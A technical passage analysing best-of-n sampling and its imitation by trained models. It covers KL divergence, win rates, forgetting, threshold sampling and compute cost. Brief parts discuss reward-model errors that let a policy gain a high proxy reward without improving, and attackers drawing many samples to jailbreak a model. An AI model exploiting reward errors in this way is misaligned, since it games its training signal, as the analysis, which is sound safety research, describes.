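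Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO, on Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. J-BOND had a higher average reward for its KL divergence than REINFORCE at any of four penalty strengths. They measured reward with the same reward model used in training. They did not report win rates against the base model in this comparison or plot best-of-n beside the trained models, so the results don't show how close J-BOND came to best-of-n.

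In another of their tests, updating the starting point gradually instead of every 50 steps significantly lowered the KL divergence while leaving the reward almost unchanged. Both versions imitate best-of-2 at each step, so the extra KL divergence came from the training procedure. Google later used J-BOND for several released models, including Gemma 1.1, which shows that the method is practical at that scale.

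### Does near-optimality justify imitation?

These papers treat best-of-n's good trade-off between win rate and KL divergence as a reason to imitate it. The near-optimality theorem supports this only weakly, because it compares ideal policies, and the good ones differ very little. A developer could use the same stored draws to train toward the optimal policy instead, by replacing $\log u$ with $u$. The choice between the two targets should depend on which is easier to learn.

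Training errors can cause a far larger gap than the theorem's gap between best-of-n and the best possible win rate. Suppose a model imitates best-of-8 exactly, except that it also shifts probability among answers of equal quality, which adds 2 nats of KL divergence for a total of 3.2. The model still wins 88.9 percent of the time, but best-of-n would win 98.5 percent at that KL divergence.

The advantage over PPO in Amini and colleagues' experiments therefore probably has other causes. The quantile score has the same scale on every prompt, and a few extreme rewards can't dominate it. Reinforcement-learning algorithms are sensitive to the scale of the reward, so this may make training more stable. The quantile score also avoids PPO's mismatch between average reward and win rate. None of the three imitation papers separates these explanations by training one algorithm on raw reward, $u$ and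 $\log u$ in turn.

The optimized reward model is the correct judge of how close a trained model comes to the frontier, because the theorem is about that reward model's scores. Measuring whether the answers are actually better requires a different judge, and the evidence there is mixed. Best-of-100 beat DPO in Amini and colleagues' summarization test, while DPO matched or beat best-of-128 in Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue test. The judge was a related reward model in the first test and GPT-4 in the second, which may partly explain the difference.

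A model trained to closely imitate best-of-n also reproduces the reward model's mistakes, so its true quality can suffer if n is too large. A developer who uses best-of-n directly can correct this by drawing fewer answers. Correcting it in a trained model requires returning to an earlier checkpoint or training again with a smaller n.

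## What KL divergence and win rate leave out

Two policies can have the same KL divergence and win rate but differ in important ways. KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed but not what has changed. Win rate against the base model barely increases once n is large. The frontier of win rate against KL divergence also does not account for the compute needed to generate samples.

### Equal KL divergence, different behaviour

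Suppose half of a base model's answers contain bulleted lists. A policy that always uses lists, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base model. If 1 percent of the base model's answers contain an invented citation, a policy with the same KL divergence could raise that share to 28 percent. Invented citations are a more serious problem than a cosmetic change like adding lists, but both policies have the same horizontal position on a frontier plot. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that policies with equal KL divergence might behave in radically different ways.

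*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a test of whether KL divergence can reveal how two models differ in behaviour. The test ran the same responses through both models to find the tokens where their predictions diverged most. It divided each token's KL divergence by the sum of the two predictions' entropies, to discount tokens where both models were uncertain. The tokens it found mostly reflected low-level differences, such as whether a model marked a list of options with headings or with bold text. This evidence covers only the largest token-level differences, but it suggests that formatting can account for a good deal of measured drift.

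Estimates of KL divergence can also miss a change. Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from one in a million to 2.15 percent without changing the relative probabilities of the others. The KL divergence is 0.193 nats, the same as for best-of-2. But a sample of 50 answers from the new policy has a one-in-three chance of omitting that answer, in which case the estimate is about −0.02 nats.

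In Gui and colleagues' experiments, the estimated KL divergence did not reflect large changes in answer length. The exact value must be at least the KL divergence between the old and new length distributions, but this lower bound can also be small. If the logarithm of length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7 in both, doubling the typical length gives a lower bound of only 0.49 nats.

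### KL divergence as protection for other abilities

The main theoretical argument that KL divergence protects other abilities is the one by Balashankar and colleagues, who compare a KL penalty to training on the old and new tasks together. They consider log-linear models,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=e^{\theta\cdot g(x,y)-A(\theta,x)},$$

where $g$ is a fixed list of features and $A$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If the base model has minimized its own fine-tuning loss, the average features of its answers match those of the fine-tuning data. Substituting this into the KL divergence turns it into the fine-tuning loss plus a constant. A KL penalty would then have the same effect as continuing to train on the original data.

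However, the proof expands the KL divergence in the wrong direction. The theorem is about $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, the usual penalty, but the proof uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$. The two lead to different policies. For a model with two equally likely answers, rewards of 0 and 1, and $\beta=1$, the usual penalty gives the better answer a probability of 73.1 percent, while training on both tasks gives it 70.7 percent. The two directions nearly agree when the drift is small, so the argument still holds approximately then. It holds exactly for the direction that Shenfeld and colleagues measured in their experiments on forgetting.

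The proof is also limited because it uses the same prompts for the old task and the new one. A developer who trains a model on dialogue usually measures KL divergence on dialogue, which may reveal little about changes in the model's ability to write code. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the loss of reward on an earlier task by the KL divergence measured on text from that task. A KL penalty on the current task's prompts, as in standard GRPO, prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

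Even on the right prompts, KL divergence only weakly limits how much worse a policy can be than the base model. Suppose the base model answers 90 percent of a set of questions correctly. A policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-2 could get only 67 percent right. A policy with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats could get every question wrong, and best-of-64 has a higher KL divergence than that, at 3.17 nats.

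Training rarely produces the worst case, so in practice it matters how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the two were closely related, while other measures they tried, such as the size of the weight changes, did not predict forgetting consistently. Later evidence for this relationship is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and lost performance on other tasks, so KL divergence accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in that loss. In the paper's comparison of two forms of supervised fine-tuning, the form with the larger KL divergence did not always cause more forgetting.

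*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured how KL divergence relates to forgetting in two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, after training them on new information. On one dataset, a larger KL divergence correlated moderately with more forgetting. On another, BioASQ, it often correlated with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each correlation used only six trained models, so a few unusual runs could have reversed its sign. These results support using KL divergence as a rough warning sign of forgetting, but not as a substitute for testing the abilities directly.

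Best-of-n avoids this kind of forgetting because it doesn't change the base model's weights. A developer can use it for dialogue and sample once for programming, and the programming answers will be as good as before. A model trained to the same KL divergence on dialogue may get worse at programming.

### The n-fold limit

Best-of-n can return an answer only if it appears among the n draws. The chance that a particular answer appears at least once is at most n times its probability in a single draw, so

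$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)\le n\,\pi_0(y\mid x).$$

Best-of-n sampling makes any set of answers at most n times as likely as it is under the base model, for any reward model and with or without ties. If the base model writes something dangerous once in 100,000 answers, best-of-16 does so at most 16 times in 100,000, even if the reward model scores dangerous answers above all others.

Best-of-n can raise an answer's probability at most n-fold. This implies that its KL divergence is at most $\log n$, but a small KL divergence doesn't imply any such limit. A policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-64 could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to 27 percent, while best-of-64 can't raise it above 0.0064 percent. If the answer were a thousand times rarer, the 27 percent would fall only to 18 percent, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability.

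This difference matters most when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that, if reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence can have a very high proxy reward without being any better than the base model. For example, suppose a fraction $1/t^2$ of the base model's answers have a proxy reward above $t$, for every $t \ge 1$. The base model's average proxy reward is then 2. A policy that gives answers with rewards above a million once in a thousand times, and otherwise answers as well as before, has an average of at least 1,000 at a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. Best-of-2 has nearly ten times the KL divergence, but it makes no answer more than twice as likely, so its average proxy reward is at most 4. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that a bounded or light-tailed reward also prevents the problem. The quantile score is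 bounded, so the policy with the highest win rate avoids the problem too. At the KL divergence of best-of-2, that policy makes no answer more than 2.55 times as likely.

The same limit makes best-of-n unlikely to return answers that the base model almost never writes. If a correct proof appears once in a million draws, best-of-64 returns it in at most about 64 of every million runs, however good the reward model is. It would take about 693,000 draws to have an even chance of finding the proof. Training can make such a proof common if the proof, or steps towards it, appear often enough during training for the model to learn from them.

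An attacker who uses best-of-n to jailbreak a model can also make a harmful answer at most n times as likely. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws, best-of-100 gives one about 1 percent of the time, but about 7,000 draws are enough for an even chance. The n-fold limit therefore offers little protection against someone who can draw many samples.

### Win rate against a stronger opponent

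The win rate of best-of-64 against the base model is 98.5 percent, and that of best-of-128 is 99.2 percent. Yet best-of-128 beats best-of-64 two times in three. Without ties, the counting argument behind the win rate $n/(n+1)$ also works when the opponent takes the best of m draws, and it gives

$$\Pr[\text{best-of-}n\text{ beats best-of-}m]=\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

Doubling n therefore produces a method that beats the old one in two thirds of comparisons, whatever the value of n. On the Elo scale, which chess and chatbot leaderboards use to turn win rates into ratings, each doubling adds 120 points. Since $\log n$ is the KL divergence plus $(n-1)/n$, each further nat of KL divergence adds about 174 points once n is large. The win-rate curve flattens because the base model already loses almost every comparison, so the win rate against it has little room to rise.

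A stronger opponent also changes which policy is best. An answer with quantile score $u$ beats best-of-m with probability $u^m$, so the best policy against that opponent tilts the base model by $u^m$ instead of $u$. Suppose the opponent is best-of-64, and the permitted KL divergence is also that of best-of-64:

| Policy | Win rate against the base model | Win rate against best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
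| Best-of-64 | 98.5% | 50.0% |
| Best policy against best-of-64 at the same KL divergence | 88.6% | 64.9% |

The second policy gives an ordinary base-model answer 22 percent of the time and otherwise concentrates on the very best ones. Its win rate is ten percentage points lower against the base model but fifteen points higher against best-of-64. So best-of-n's shortfall of less than one percentage point applies only to win rates against the base model.

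Balashankar and colleagues study a related case, in which a developer trains a model and then applies best-of-n to it. They compare the trained and base models after applying best-of-n to both. In this comparison, training toward rewards that rise more steeply near the top works better than training toward $u$, which is optimal for ordinary win rate, or $\log u$, the target for imitating best-of-n. The reward $e^{5u}$ is almost optimal for best-of-2, and $e^{10u}$ is almost optimal for best-of-4. They still measure KL divergence on the trained model before best-of-n, because developers may also want to use that model in other ways.

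Against any opponent other than the base model, Sriraman and Block's guarantee weakens as $L$ grows, where $L$ is the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for an answer to the base model's. Best-of-64 makes no answer more than 64 times as likely as the base model does, so against it $L$ can be up to 64 and the guarantee can be far weaker. Their rule of sampling from the top $1/M$ of answers may also need many more draws, because an opponent's answers can cluster around the cutoff. If the opponent's answers are all better than anything the base model writes, best-of-n never wins, however large n is.

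### The cost of draws

Best-of-n comes close to the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence, but not for a given number of draws. Rewind-and-repeat, also called threshold sampling, needs fewer draws on average to reach the same win rate, but its KL divergence is higher. If a fraction $q$ of the base model's answers reach its threshold, it takes $1/q$ draws on average and has the win rate of $1-q/2$ and KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$ given earlier.

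At a win rate of 90 percent, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Average draws |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, using a random number of draws | 1.303 | 10.0 |
| Best-of-9 | 1.308 | 9 |
| Threshold sampling | 1.609 | 5 |

Threshold sampling saves draws because it stops at the first answer whose reward passes the threshold, while best-of-n always draws n answers. To reach the same high win rate, it needs about half as many draws on average as best-of-n, but its KL divergence is about 0.31 nats higher. A standard result on sequential search shows that when each draw takes the same amount of compute and the developer knows the distribution of rewards, no stopping rule has a higher win rate for the same average number of draws.

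Threshold sampling also has a smaller maximum increase in any answer's probability than best-of-9. When the number of draws varies, the n-fold limit holds with n as the average number of draws, and all three methods in the table reach that limit for the best answers. Threshold sampling, which averages five draws, therefore makes no answer more than five times as likely, while best-of-9 makes the best answers nine times as likely. A developer who worries mainly about rare, badly overrated answers might prefer threshold sampling despite its higher KL divergence.

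Similar ideas appeared earlier in work on AI safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "satisficers", which take the first option above a threshold, and "quantilizers", which choose at random from a top percentile. Threshold sampling does both, because it draws its options at random from the base model. According to the paper, such methods probably aren't worth using as safety measures for AI agents, because they limit an agent's planning on every task.

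Threshold sampling has practical drawbacks. At a 90 percent win rate, about one request in 90 takes more than 20 draws. Threshold sampling also saves work only if it draws answers one at a time, so it can be slower than best-of-n, which can generate all its answers at once. Most importantly, the right threshold differs between prompts, and the developer usually doesn't know it. Estimating where the top fifth of rewards begins for a new prompt takes extra draws, but a single threshold for all prompts may be trivial to reach on some and almost unreachable on others. When Balashankar and colleagues tested trained models with this method, they set the threshold at the 85th percentile for each prompt and stopped after 32 draws.

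One advantage is that the number of draws gives an estimate of the KL divergence. If the method stops at draw $M$, the estimate by Beirami and colleagues is

$$1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{M-1},$$

or zero if the first draw qualifies. The term $1/k$ appears whenever the first k draws all fail, which has probability $(1-q)^k$. The average is therefore $\sum_k(1-q)^k/k=\log(1/q)$, exactly the KL divergence. The developer doesn't need the model's probabilities or the value of $q$.

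Beirami and colleagues leave open how best to trade off computation, reward and KL divergence, and suggest that the best method may combine best-of-n with threshold sampling.

### Training once or drawing every time

A trained model needs only one draw per request, but the developer has to pay for the training first. Let one draw cost one unit, scoring an answer cost $s$ units, and training cost $T$ units. The trained model becomes cheaper than best-of-n after

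$$\frac{T}{n(1+s)-1}$$

requests. Suppose training costs as much as 10 million draws and scoring an answer costs a fifth of a draw. Best-of-9 then costs 10.8 units per request, and training pays for itself after about 1.02 million requests. Threshold sampling with five draws on average costs 6 units, so the break-even point is 2 million.

These figures assume that the trained model wins 90 percent of its comparisons. A model that wins about 85 percent, as BoNBoN did in dialogue, is closer to best-of-6, which wins 85.7 percent and uses 7.2 units per request. Compared with best-of-6, the trained model would have to serve about 1.6 million requests to recover the same training budget.

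The choice between best-of-n and training usually depends on the number of requests between training runs. A company that serves a popular assistant may pass a million requests within hours, so training is much cheaper for it. A research group with a few thousand difficult questions would do better with best-of-n, as would a developer who changes the reward model every week, because best-of-n can use a new reward model immediately. Cost alone also favours a trained model more as n grows, since a 99 percent win rate with best-of-n takes 99 draws per request. But comparing them on cost is fair only if training can produce a model of the same quality without more harmful drift.
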